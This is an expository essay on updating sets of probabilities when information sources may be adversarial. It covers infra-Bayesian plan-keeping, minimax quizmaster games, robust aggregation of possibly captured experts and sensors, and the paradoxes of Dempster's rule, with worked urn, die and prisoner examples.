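Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe *b* as value that the observation has already settled. They also point out that the agent needs to track only the extreme members of the set, because the update never creates new ones. For the urn, these are the prior with no blue marbles and the prior with no yellow ones. After "not yellow", they become:

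| Prior | Yellow pays | Weight on red | Weight on blue | *b* | Bet on red | Bet on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blue | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No blue | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| No yellow | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays 1, the lowest value is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue, so the agent bets on blue. If yellow pays nothing, the lowest value is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so it bets on red. The agent used these same values to make its plan. The update only moves part of each sum into *b*, so the plan cannot rank below an alternative that it ranked above before.

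It also keeps strict preferences. In the example where the best plan paid 2 on red and 1 on blue, that bet is still worth 4/3 after "not yellow", compared with 1.17 for a bet that pays 1.5 on each colour and 1 for a bet that pays 3 on red. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility results do not apply, because the updated belief is no longer a set of probability distributions.

The weights usually add up to less than 1 after an update, so the agent rescales:

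new V(*f*) = [V(*f* on E, *g* outside) − V(0 on E, *g* outside)] / [V(1 on E, *g* outside) − V(0 on E, *g* outside)].

This subtracts the same number from every act and divides by the same number, so no choice changes. With only one prior, the terms that involve *g* cancel and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, so only an agent with a set of priors needs to remember what would have happened outside E.

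Two choices of *g* produce rules from the previous section. If *g* is the best possible outcome everywhere outside E, the agent ranks its options as Gilboa and Schmeidler's pessimistic rule does, and the figures for the urn match those from Dempster's rule. If *g* is the worst possible outcome, the urn figures are 1 for red and 0 for blue, as under the geometric rule. If *g* is between these extremes, the agent may want to hedge. For example, if yellow pays 1/2, bets on red and blue are each worth 1/3, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever the urn contains.

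Kosoy has acknowledged that the rule is equivalent to one in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper, and regards the connection with learning theory as the main novelty. The pairs do help when an intermediate off-event payoff gives preferences that no set of priors explains. Because each pair stores *b* alongside the weights, the agent can represent these preferences and keep updating them.

Since the agent doesn't discard any pair for making the report unlikely, the order of the evidence doesn't matter either. Kosoy and Appel proved that updating on one event and then another, with the same *g*, gives the same result as updating on both at once. An adversary therefore can't pass as honest by contradicting himself, as he could with an agent that used maximum likelihood updating after each report.

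### What keeping the plan does for the captured source

Suppose the probability of capture is 0.6 and a ticket on H costs 0.45. The best plan is to buy the ticket whatever the source says, for an expected gain of 0.05, and an agent that keeps its plans will do so. A full Bayesian agent, which updates every prior, refuses the ticket after either report. If adversaries always lie, the ticket is worth only 0.36 after "H" but 0.64 after "not-H", and an agent planning in advance takes both figures into account. The full Bayesian agent refuses after "H" because adversaries might always lie, and after "not-H" because they might always tell the truth.

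More generally, the agent can always plan to ignore the report, so the best plan guarantees at least as much expected utility as the best choice without the report. An agent that keeps its plans therefore has no reason to avoid free information. A captured source cannot lower the expected utility that the agent can guarantee itself, provided the agent's set of possible adversaries includes the real one. Hanany and Klibanoff give the value of information as one reason for wanting dynamic consistency.

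Keeping the plan also stops the agent from selling too cheaply. When the probability of capture is 0.2, the full Bayesian agent would sell its ticket on H for anything above 0.08 after "not-H". Judged in advance, holding the ticket is worth exactly 0.50. A plan to sell it at price *p* after "not-H" guarantees 0.36 + 0.5*p*, which reaches 0.50 when *p* is 0.28, so the agent will not sell for less than 0.28. If it has nothing else at stake, it will pay no more than 0.72 for a ticket after "H", so it is cautious in both buying and selling.

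### Guarantees for an agent that learns

Kosoy and Appel's larger aim is to design an agent that learns over many rounds. Each of its hypotheses constrains the environment but may leave much unspecified. The agent gives the hypotheses ordinary prior probabilities and assumes the worst only about what each one leaves unspecified. A hypothesis under which every act is equally good doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the possibility that an adversary might control everything need not paralyse it. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an online introduction, such an agent can also group detailed states of the world together and still have a guarantee about how well it will do.

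The guarantee applies to learnable classes of hypotheses. If the environment obeys one of the hypotheses in the class, then in the long run the agent will do at least as well, on average, as an agent could guarantee by knowing that hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, express this as a limit on regret. Over T rounds, the regret for a hypothesis is

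T × (the highest expected reward per round that the hypothesis lets an agent guarantee) − (the expected total reward it actually gets),

calculated for the worst environment that obeys the hypothesis. That environment may react to everything that has happened so far. A class is learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret for every hypothesis in it below a constant times T to some power less than 1. The average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

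The choice of hypotheses greatly affects how well a learner must do. In an example from Aryal and colleagues, one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every round. The agent can guarantee an average of 0.4 by always playing the second machine. By this standard it has no regret, even if the first machine pays with probability 0.7 every round and the second with 0.4. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the first machine always pays with probability at least 0.6, and this is true, a successful learner must end up averaging at least 0.6.

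Researchers studying adversarial environments usually compare the agent with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose a weaker comparison because an earlier result showed that, in some problems with many steps, regret against that strategy must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Two kinds of problem now have explicit bounds. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards it has to discover. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gave each arm a fixed but unknown set of distributions, from which an adversary picks one every round, and proved a bound for classes with a linear structure. Appel and Kosoy improved it, and proved another for tasks that the agent repeats in episodes of several steps. Leaving out logarithms and some constants that describe the geometry of the problem, the bounds are:

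| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandits, with hypotheses of dimension Z | Z²√T | Z√T |
| Episodes of L steps, with S states and A actions | L²(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | L√(S³AT) |

When T is a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The new bound for episodes grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only with enough episodes. The improvement from L² to L comes from an assumption about reward size that is absent from the earlier work.

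Their algorithm makes predictions by running an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that wagers against the market's probabilities when those probabilities conflict with the hypothesis. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the market must move towards probabilities that the true hypotheses allow. An extra, pessimistic bettor makes money whenever the market predicts too much reward. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can match its regret in the episode problem.

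These results support worst-case reasoning much more than they support the updating rule. The hypotheses are ordinary sets of distributions without a stored *b*, and the betting market does not use an off-event payoff to update. *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, a forum post about the bandit results, acknowledges that the bound is for the worst hypothesis in the class and so is not "Bayesian" in any non-trivial sense. It leaves the extension beyond sets of distributions as an open question.

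The guarantee is also of limited use against a patient liar. Suppose one hypothesis is that a report of "H" is true with probability at least 0.72 in every round. An adversary who tells the truth a thousand times and then lies when it matters violates this hypothesis, so the agent has only the guarantee from some weaker one. Even when the hypothesis holds, a regret of about √T over 10,000 rounds would allow the agent to lose the largest possible reward 100 times, which could cover the losses from a few lies on the most important occasions.

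### Should branches that did not happen matter?

Critics of plan-keeping can point to the urn. Suppose two people started with the same beliefs and have both learned that the marble is not yellow. They face the same two bets, but one chooses blue and the other red, solely because yellow would have paid the first person and not the second, though it can no longer pay either of them. If the urn contains no blue marbles, the person who bet on blue is certain to lose, and their only defense is that yellow would probably have come up and paid.

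The usual reply, which Hanany and Klibanoff take from the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen, is that the agent's preferences were never separable. It liked the bet on blue because blue and yellow together had a known chance of 2/3. If, when the agent made its plan, the value of winning on blue could depend on what yellow paid, it is hard to see why that should change once the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow. This seems a good answer to someone who accepts the maxmin rule for plans and objects only to its consequences after a report, but it gives someone who doubts the rule itself another reason to doubt it.

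To keep its plan, the agent also has to know its off-event payoff, which is what it would have received if the source had said something else. When the source says "H" and the agent must choose between a ticket and cash, the amount of cash that is as good as the ticket ranges from 0.72 to 0.90 depending on this payoff, as the table in the previous section shows. Anyone who can mislead the agent about the payoff can therefore influence its choice without saying anything false about H or the source. An agent that receives a message it never imagined, as Judy Benjamin did, has no plan to keep. It could make up values for *g* afterwards, but using the best outcome gives a different rule from using the worst, so the agent would still face the disagreement between rules that it was trying to escape.

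The difficulty is often minor in ordinary cases. Someone deciding whether to buy a ticket often has no other payoffs that depend on what the source says. Keeping the plan then gives the same buying price as full Bayesian updating, 0.72, and the agent can calculate it without knowing its wealth. The off-event payoff matters when the agent already holds other bets, or when its options after one report were part of a plan that covered both reports.

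The economist Marciano Siniscalchi has proposed that the agent should instead accept that its preferences will change and plan around its own later choices. Working backwards, if yellow pays 1, the agent predicts that it will bet on red after hearing "not yellow", so it rules out planning to bet on blue. It settles for a guaranteed 1/3 unless somebody offers a binding bet on blue before the draw, in which case it pays up to 1/3 for that bet.

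Such an agent is never surprised by its own behaviour, and its choice after a report depends only on what can still happen. But it still bears the costs that Hanany and Klibanoff wanted to remove. It will pay to bind itself, and it will pay up to 0.05 to avoid the source that is captured with probability 0.6. If it can place a binding order for the ticket before the source reports, at no extra charge, it will do so and end up with the same ticket as the agent that keeps its plans.

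## The view that reporting should be treated as a game against the source

An agent that plans for the worst possible reporting rule is, in effect, playing a game against whoever chooses the rule. van Ommen and colleagues take this literally. Their game generalizes the Monty Hall problem, so they call the players the quizmaster and the contestant:

- Chance picks an outcome, using probabilities that both players know.
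- The quizmaster sees the outcome and sends one message from a fixed list. The message must be true.
- The contestant sees only the message and announces a probability for each outcome.
- A loss function scores the announcement against the true outcome.

The quizmaster tries to maximize the average loss that the contestant is trying to minimize. Neither knows the other's strategy. The contestant assigns each outcome a single probability instead of a range, choosing probabilities that limit the loss a hostile reporting rule can cause.

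The most useful loss function here is logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to the true outcome. Measured in nats, the loss is 0 if the contestant was certain of the true outcome, 0.693 if they gave it a probability of 1/2, and infinite if they ruled it out.

### A die and three doors

Suppose the quizmaster rolls a fair die and may say only "it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}" or "it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}". If he gives the first message, conditioning on it assigns each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. The worst-case optimal prediction instead assigns 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4. After the second message, it assigns 1/3 each to 5 and 6, and again 1/6 each to 3 and 4.

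| Prediction | Loss on 1, 2, 5 or 6 | Loss on 3 or 4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 each | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.099 | 1.792 | 1.330 |

The quizmaster has a choice only when the die shows 3 or 4, and the loss is then the same whichever message he sends. The averages in the table therefore hold for every reporting rule, and a contestant who says 1/4 has a higher average loss under all of them, including friendly ones. The contestant cannot guarantee an average loss below 1.330, because if the quizmaster tosses a fair coin whenever he has a choice, 1/3 and 1/6 are the correct conditional probabilities and no prediction does better.

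In the Monty Hall problem, the probability that the prize is behind the contestant's original door is 1/3, and the probability that it is behind the other closed door is 2/3. A contestant who has to pick a door should switch, which wins 2/3 of the time.

The answer for the die depends on a condition that van Ommen and colleagues call reverse coarsening at random. A reporting rule satisfies this condition if each outcome has the same conditional probability after every message that includes it. The coin-tossing quizmaster satisfies it because 3 has a probability of 1/6 after either message. Under logarithmic loss, a rule that satisfies the condition is the hardest for the contestant, and its conditional probabilities are the contestant's best predictions.

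The definition must also cover messages the quizmaster never sends, because he may do best by never sending some message. The probabilities of such a message's outcomes must add up to no more than 1. Suppose a car is behind one of four doors in a row, with probabilities 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and the quizmaster must leave two neighbouring doors closed. His best strategy never leaves the middle pair closed. The doors' conditional probabilities are then 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, and those of the middle pair add up to 5/6, as the rule allows. With this addition, every game has exactly one set of probabilities that meets the definition, whereas coarsening at random is often impossible to satisfy.

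### Does the answer depend on the loss function?

Unlike a Bayesian, a minimax agent may not be able to work out a probability before deciding what to use it for, because the worst reporting rule for one task may not be the worst for another.

Suppose that in the Monty Hall problem, one of the two doors the contestant didn't pick is replaced by two half-doors, each hiding the car with probability 1/6. The host opens either the full door or both half-doors. Under logarithmic loss, the contestant assigns probability 1/3 to the door they picked in both cases. Under Brier loss, which sums the squared errors over all outcomes, they assign it 0.38 if the host opens the half-doors and 0.28 if he opens the full door.

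van Ommen and colleagues worked out exactly which lists of messages avoid this problem, leaving aside games that split into separate smaller ones and messages contained in others. For loss functions that treat all outcomes alike, the hardest reporting rule is always the same if every message leaves only two outcomes open. It is also the same if the list has a certain exchange property: take any two messages, remove from the first an outcome that the second lacks, and some outcome found only in the second can replace it to give another message on the list. Lists in which each message rules out a single outcome have this property, and so does a list of all sets of doors of a given size. For any other list, there are starting probabilities for which logarithmic and Brier loss disagree.

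The die's messages belong to neither class. Replacing 1 with 5 or 6 in {1, 2, 3, 4} gives a set the quizmaster cannot announce. The two loss functions still agree for a fair die because the die is symmetric. They disagree for a die that lands on 1 more often than on 2 but lands on 5 and 6 equally often.

It seems reasonable to call the answer a belief when it is the same for every such loss function. When it varies, it is closer to advice about a particular task. Logarithmic loss has a better claim than most to be the default because of its connection with betting. Suppose the contestant plays repeatedly, divides all his money among the outcomes in proportion to his announced probabilities, and reinvests his winnings. His money grows at a rate given by the average logarithm of (probability × payout). The payouts contribute the same amount to this average however he divides his money, so the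 minimax prediction for logarithmic loss guarantees the fastest growth whatever the odds.

### When the adversary chooses

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2007) describes the agent's opponent as a bookie who picks a distribution from the agent's set of priors. If the bookie picks before the report, the agent should follow the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. If the bookie picks afterwards, the agent should update every prior and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the updated distributions.

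The second bookie would make the contestant in the die game go back to predicting 1/4 for each number. After either message, the worst quizmaster sends that message whenever he can, which makes all four numbers equally likely. The contestant is then using a different worst case for each message, which was Gong and Meng's complaint about full Bayesian updating, and has an average loss of 1.386 instead of the achievable 1.330. In the Monty Hall problem, the same reasoning gives 1/2 for each closed door and a loss of 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the prediction of 1/3 and 2/3.

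On this account, an agent that abandons its plan after hearing the report has switched from one opponent to the other. The first bookie seems the better model of a source, because a source's habits are usually set before it says anything. The second is more like someone who knows the source's habits and chooses which bets to offer after hearing the report. An agent facing such an opponent does have to consider the worst case for each report separately.

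### The captured source as a game

Van Ommen and colleagues do not allow quizmasters to lie, and they leave relaxing this rule to future work. Modeling a captured source requires only a small change to the game. Chance determines whether H is true, whether the source is captured, and what an honest source says, while the adversary chooses only the captured source's report.

Suppose the agent gives probability *q* to whichever hypothesis the source reports, with *q* above 1/2. The adversary then does the most damage by always lying. The report is true with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the expected loss is

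−0.72 ln *q* − 0.28 ln(1 − *q*).

This loss is smallest at *q* = 0.72, where it equals 0.72 × 0.3285 + 0.28 × 1.2730 = 0.593. If *q* is 1/2 or lower, the agent cannot guarantee a loss below 0.693, so 0.72 is the minimax prediction. Putting other values of *q* into the formula gives the first column of losses below. The second column uses 0.90 and 0.10 in place of 0.72 and 0.28, because a report is true 90% of the time if adversaries copy the honest source.

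| Probability given to the reported hypothesis | Loss if adversaries always lie | Loss if they copy the honest source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (minimax) | 0.593 | 0.423 |
| 0.767 (Dempster's rule after "H") | 0.599 | 0.385 |
| 0.90 (trust the source) | 0.721 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 (ignore the report) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If adversaries lie, trusting the source is worse than ignoring it, even though the source is honest 80% of the time, because logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Dempster's rule does almost as well as the minimax prediction against liars and better against adversaries who are building up trust, so not accounting for liars does little harm in this case.

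The loss is greater when the probability of capture is 0.6. The minimax agent then ignores the report and stays at 0.50, while Dempster's rule moves to 0.60 and has a loss of 0.770 if adversaries always lie. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring a report is a minimax strategy if the agent has an exact prior for H and its set of distributions includes one under which the report is unrelated to H. With a capture probability of 0.6, an adversary can produce such a distribution by telling the truth about 23% of the time, which makes reports true exactly half the time. This becomes possible once the probability of capture reaches 4/9, above which full Bayesian updating dilates. The minimax agent avoids the dilation and still buys the ticket priced at 0.45.

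An agent that uses the minimax prediction to price trades can lose money on average. Suppose the probability of capture is 0.2 and the agent treats 0.72 as its probability of H after a report of "H". It would sell a ticket that pays 1 if H is true for 0.75 and expect to gain 0.03. If adversaries tell the truth, the ticket is worth 0.92 and the agent loses 0.17 on average. The worst adversary for this trade differs from the worst adversary under logarithmic loss, because logarithmic loss treats H and not-H alike and selling a ticket on H does not.

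The agent's prediction can also differ from the long-run frequency of true reports. If adversaries tell the truth, 92% of the reports to which the agent assigns probability 0.72 will be true. Grünwald and Halpern call an updating rule calibrated if the true conditional probability always lies in the agent's updated set, whichever prior is correct. They show that a calibrated rule whose sets are as small as possible must apply Bayes' rule to every prior, conditioning either on the report or on some coarser description of it. An agent that requires calibration may therefore be unable to minimize its worst-case loss.

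### Several sources, some of them captured

With several sources, the agent also has to consider how their errors are related, which matters even if all of them are honest. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies an agent that hears two honest experts' probabilities for an event but doesn't know what evidence they have. It measures regret, here the agent's squared error minus that of someone who knows how the experts' evidence arises. If the experts' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, a simple formula that combines their log odds keeps the worst-case regret just under 0.0226, and no formula can get below about 0.0225. If their evidence may be related in any way, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.25, which the agent can achieve by always saying 1/2.

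*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) adds adversaries. Each of *n* experts reports yes or no, and *k* of them are adversarial. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The adversaries know the truth and everyone's reports, and they can coordinate. Regret is now the agent's loss minus the loss of someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth.

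If the loss is the absolute difference between the prediction and the truth, the best rule is one that sports judges already use: drop the *k* highest and the *k* lowest reports and average the rest. With ten experts and two adversaries, the agent removes two yeses and two noes. Six yeses then give a prediction of 4/6, and eight or more give 1. If the two answers start out equally likely and honest experts are right 90% of the time, Guo and Kong's formula for the worst-case regret becomes

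0.1 × (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ),

where γ is the proportion of adversaries. This is 0.10 with no adversaries and 0.133 when a fifth of the experts are adversaries. The number of experts makes no difference, because a hundred honest experts may all have made the same mistake. The trimmed average is optimal until γ reaches 4/9, when the regret is 0.5 and the agent might as well guess. This is the same limit as for the single captured source, since adversaries can then cancel out everything the honest experts contribute.

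The agent needs to know *k* to use this rule, and Guo and Kong find that the regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in its estimate. In the example with two adversaries among ten experts, the worst case works out as follows:

| Number of adversaries the agent assumes | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.16 |

Overestimating by one costs much less than underestimating by one.

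Under squared loss, the agent needs to know more. Guo and Kong show that if it doesn't know the experts' accuracy or the prior, it can do no better than always saying 1/2, even when everyone is honest. If it knows both, the best rule in the same example stays between 0.133 and 0.867, and its worst-case regret is 0.116. They tested this rule on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a random part of the same data, and added adversaries that always contradicted the majority. The rule beat simple averaging and majority vote, though majority vote came close. When there were few adversaries and they answered at random, simple averaging did better because the robust rule was too cautious.

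These results depend on experts answering only yes or no. If experts report probabilities, a single adversary can make the whole panel useless. Suppose one honest expert may know the answer, while the others know nothing and report 1/2. The adversary contradicts the informed expert with equal certainty. The agent sees one forecast of 1, one of 0 and many of 1/2, and cannot tell whether to believe the 1 or the 0. Its best prediction is 1/2, and its worst-case regret is 0.25 however many honest experts there are. Honest experts with independent evidence can produce regret that high only in the limit, as their number grows.

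An adversary who controls several sources must also decide how to lie. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, simulated 20 sensors that each answer four yes-or-no questions and are wrong 10% of the time. The adversary chooses how often the sensors it controls reverse their readings, and the centre that combines the reports has to guess that rate.

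| What the centre knows | Adversary's best strategy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor is captured with probability 0.3 | Always reverse | 3.5% |
| Exactly 6 of the 20 are captured | Reverse half the time | 0.04% |
| Each sensor is captured with probability 0.45 | Always reverse | 33% |
| Exactly 9 of the 20 are captured | Always reverse | 5.5% |

If the centre can identify a sensor that always lies, it can reverse the sensor's answers and learn as much as it would from an honest one. For this reason, Abrardo and colleagues argue that discarding reports from suspicious sensors, a common defence, can throw away useful information. Knowing exactly how many sensors are captured makes them easier to identify, and with only six captured, the adversary does better to send pure noise. With exactly eight, no single strategy is best, and the adversary has to randomize between strategies.

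### Sources that are not trying to do harm

Van Ommen and colleagues answer the objection that real sources rarely try to do the most damage by saying that the guarantee doesn't depend on the source's motives. The minimax prediction limits the expected loss under every reporting rule the agent has allowed for, whether the rule comes from an enemy, a careless clerk or a machine fault, and any other prediction risks a larger loss under some rule. They also show that when the worst-case optimal strategies don't depend on the loss function, they remain worst-case optimal even if the two players have different loss functions. The quizmaster therefore need not want exactly what hurts the contestant, but the model still doesn't cover a newspaper that only wants to sell copies.

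The reply works very well for the die, where the cautious prediction beats the naive one against every quizmaster. It is weaker for the captured source, where caution can increase the average loss. If adversaries always say "H", for example, the minimax agent's average loss is 0.499, compared with 0.456 for an agent that expected this. Most of the difference comes from reports of "not-H", to which the minimax agent assigns a probability of only 0.72 when it should assign 0.90.

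The guarantee also assumes a 0.2 probability of capture. If the true probability is 0.6 and adversaries always lie, predicting 0.72 has an expected loss of 0.933, compared with 0.693 for ignoring the report.

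## Where treating the report as bad news gives strange results

Gilboa and Schmeidler's pessimistic rule treats every report as bad news, because the agent imagines that it would otherwise have received the best possible outcome. The agent's worst case is therefore one in which the report was likely all along. A captured source is most likely to say "H" if the adversary makes it say "H" whether or not H is true. An adversary who always lies is more dangerous to believe, but he says "H" less often, since he says it only when H is false. The agent evaluates the report as if it faced the first, less dangerous adversary, so its pessimism about receiving the report leads it to trust what the report says.

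### A ticket with something else at stake

Suppose the probability of capture is 0.2 and the source has just said "H". The agent may pay 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 if H is true, so buying gains 0.25 if H is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. If the source had said "not-H", there would have been no ticket for sale and the agent would have received an amount M. This is the off-event payoff. Judged before the report, the expected gains are:

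Buy: 0.25 × (0.36 + 0.1*a*) − 0.75 × (0.04 + 0.1*b*) + M × (0.60 − 0.1*a* − 0.1*b*)

Decline: M × (0.60 − 0.1*a* − 0.1*b*)

If M is 0, the worst adversary for a buyer is one who always lies. Buying then has an expected gain of 0.09 − 0.105 = −0.015, so the agent declines.

If M is positive, the worst adversary for an agent that declines is one who always says "H", which reduces the agent's chance of receiving M to 0.40. Declining therefore guarantees 0.4M. For M up to 0.25, the worst adversary for an agent that buys is still the liar, who says "H" only half the time and so leaves a 0.50 chance of receiving M. Buying therefore guarantees −0.015 + 0.5M, which is more than 0.4M once M exceeds 0.15.

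| M | Buying guarantees | Declining guarantees | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.015 | 0 | Decline |
| 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.040 | Decline |
| 0.15 | 0.060 | 0.060 | Either |
| 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.080 | Buy |
| 0.25 | 0.110 | 0.100 | Buy |

When M is above 0.25, buying is better by 0.01, no matter how large M is. The ticket's own best outcome is a gain of 0.25, so an agent that fixes the best outcome for the other report always buys.

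If M is real, buying is the right choice by the maxmin rule. The liar who makes the ticket a bad purchase also makes the agent more likely to receive M, and this more than covers the loss on the ticket. If M is imaginary, nothing covers that loss, and an agent that buys because of M loses an average of 0.03 per ticket if adversaries lie.

Imagining a disaster has the same effect as imagining a prize. If M is negative, the worst case for an agent that declines the ticket is an adversary who never says "H". The agent therefore buys once M is below −0.15. So it refuses the ticket only when little depends on what else the source might have said.

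The overpayment also grows with the probability of capture, *c*. After "H", an agent that imagines the best outcome will pay up to (0.9 + 0.1*c*)/(1 + *c*) for the ticket, which is worth 0.9(1 − *c*) if adversaries lie.

| Probability of capture | Most the agent will pay | Value if adversaries lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

James Dow and Sérgio Werlang proved in their 1992 commentary on Gilboa and Schmeidler, *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs*, that Dempster's rule is in general not optimal in advance. They contrast this with Brown's earlier result that Bayes' rule is optimal in advance for an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The ticket with M = 0 is a simple example of how Dempster's rule fails. The agent's best plan is to decline, which guarantees 0. Dempster's rule gives H a probability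 of 0.767 after the report "H", so the agent buys at 0.75 and carries out a plan that guaranteed only −0.015.

### More caution at the start, less at the end

The same reversal can happen when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) describes two urns with three balls each. Each urn holds a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that may be either colour. A coin toss decided the third ball's colour in the first urn, but the agent doesn't know how it was chosen in the second. A ticket pays 1 if the next ball drawn from a given urn is black.

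Before any draw, a maxmin agent values the ticket at 0.50 for the first urn and 0.33 for the second. Someone then draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. The agent keeps only the priors under which this draw was at least four-fifths as likely as under the best-fitting prior, and updates those.

| | Ordinary Bayesian, either urn | Maxmin agent, coin-toss urn | Maxmin agent, unknown urn |
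|---|---|---|---|
| Before any draw | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After a black ball from each | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

After seeing the same evidence about both urns, the cautious agent prefers the one it knows less about, and will pay more for a ticket on it than a Bayesian who was never cautious. If it had kept only the most successful prior, it would have valued that ticket at 0.67.

Heyen traces this to the extreme priors in the agent's original set. The prior that best predicts a black ball assigns probability 1 to the third ball being black, and a more moderate agent does not have that prior. An agent that starts with probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 for a black third ball values the ticket at 0.42 before the draw and 0.52 after it. This moderate agent is less cautious than the other maxmin agent before the draw but more cautious after it. This reversal cannot happen under full Bayesian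 updating, because an agent that starts with more priors always ends with at least as many posteriors.

A softer threshold would prevent the reversal in this example, but Heyen proved that for any threshold above zero, some urns and draws produce the same kind of reversal. He recommends full Bayesian updating from a set that leaves out the priors that put all their probability on one answer. Some restriction like this is necessary because a full Bayesian agent with the complete set would still value the ticket at 0.33 after seeing a thousand black balls.

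### A sure loss

In the three prisoners puzzle, where one prisoner will live, Dempster's rule can make the agent lose money in every state. The agent assigns mass 1/3 to "A lives", leaving open which name the guard gives, 1/3 to "B lives and the guard names C", and 1/3 to "C lives and the guard names B". If the guard says that B will die, the rule removes the second mass and rescales the other two to 1/2 each, so A's chance of living rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It also rises to 1/2 if the guard names C.

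A bookmaker with these beliefs expects to profit from selling a ticket that pays 1 if A lives at any price above 1/3, so he sells one for 0.34. After the guard has spoken, he expects to profit from buying the ticket at any price below 1/2, so he buys it back for 0.49. This is a sure loss of 0.15, whichever prisoner lives and whichever name the guard gave, and it approaches 1/6 as the prices get closer to 1/3 and 1/2. The geometric rule also produces a sure loss, but with the trades reversed. It gives A no chance of living after either answer, so a bookmaker who had bought the ticket for 0.33 would then sell it for 0.01.

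Dempster's rule and full Bayesian updating both rely on a different guard for each answer. But a full Bayesian agent would not buy the ticket back at 0.49, because its lower probability is 0. It therefore avoids a sure loss, though it misses some good bets.

Gong and Meng call the prisoner who uses Dempster's rule "the optimist" because he feels happier whatever the guard says. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the same rule pessimistic, and both labels make sense. An agent that imagines a prize for hearing "C" is sorry to hear "B", so it supposes that the guard was always inclined to say "B". Such a guard is good news for A but the worst case for someone betting on C. After "B", C's chance of living is between 1/2 and 1, depending on the guard, and Dempster's rule gives 1/2.

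The captured source also exposes the agent to a sure loss, though not on H. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the source is captured. Before the report, the probability of capture is exactly 0.20. Under Dempster's rule, it rises to 1/3 after either report. An agent that sells the ticket for 0.21 before the report and buys it back for 0.33 afterward loses 0.12 in every state. Either report makes the agent more suspicious of the source, because an adversary might have been determined to send that report.

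### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

Treating the report as bad news can also give the agent a definite opinion with no basis. In Gelman's example, which Gong and Meng discuss, the agent knows nothing about a fight between a boxer and a wrestler. A witness then says whether the winner matched a coin flip (heads for the boxer, tails for the wrestler). Whichever answer the witness gives, Dempster's rule puts the boxer's chance of having won at exactly 1/2.

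The agent gets this number by treating the report as bad news. If the witness says that the fight matched the coin, the agent imagines that it has lost a prize it would have won had they not matched, and fears that a match was certain from the start. A match is certain only if somebody fixed the fight to follow the coin, so the boxer wins exactly when the coin lands heads, with probability 1/2. If the witness says that they did not match, the agent supposes that somebody fixed the fight to go against the coin, and again arrives at 1/2.

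Most people would assume that the coin had nothing to do with the fight. If the agent builds this into its set of priors, a match has probability 1/2 however good the boxer is. Every prior then gives the witness's statement the same probability, so maximum likelihood updating keeps them all, and the boxer's chance still ranges from 0 to 1. The agent gets the precise answer only if its priors allow for a fixed fight, and it is odd that allowing for this would make the agent more certain about the boxer's chance.

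It also lets a seller exploit the agent. A maxmin agent that knows nothing about the fight will not pay even 0.01 for a ticket on the boxer. If the seller tosses a coin and has the witness say truthfully whether the winner matched it, the agent will pay up to 0.50 for that ticket, and the same for one on the wrestler.

### Optimism and pessimism pushed to the limit

So far the agent has been a pure pessimist. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, studied agents that are partly optimistic. Such an agent has an ordinary probability distribution but does not fully trust it, and values an act at

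(1 − δ) × expected utility + δ × [α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome].

Here δ is the agent's lack of confidence in its distribution, and α is its degree of optimism, from 0 (pure pessimism) to 1 (pure optimism). Economists call beliefs of this form neo-additive.

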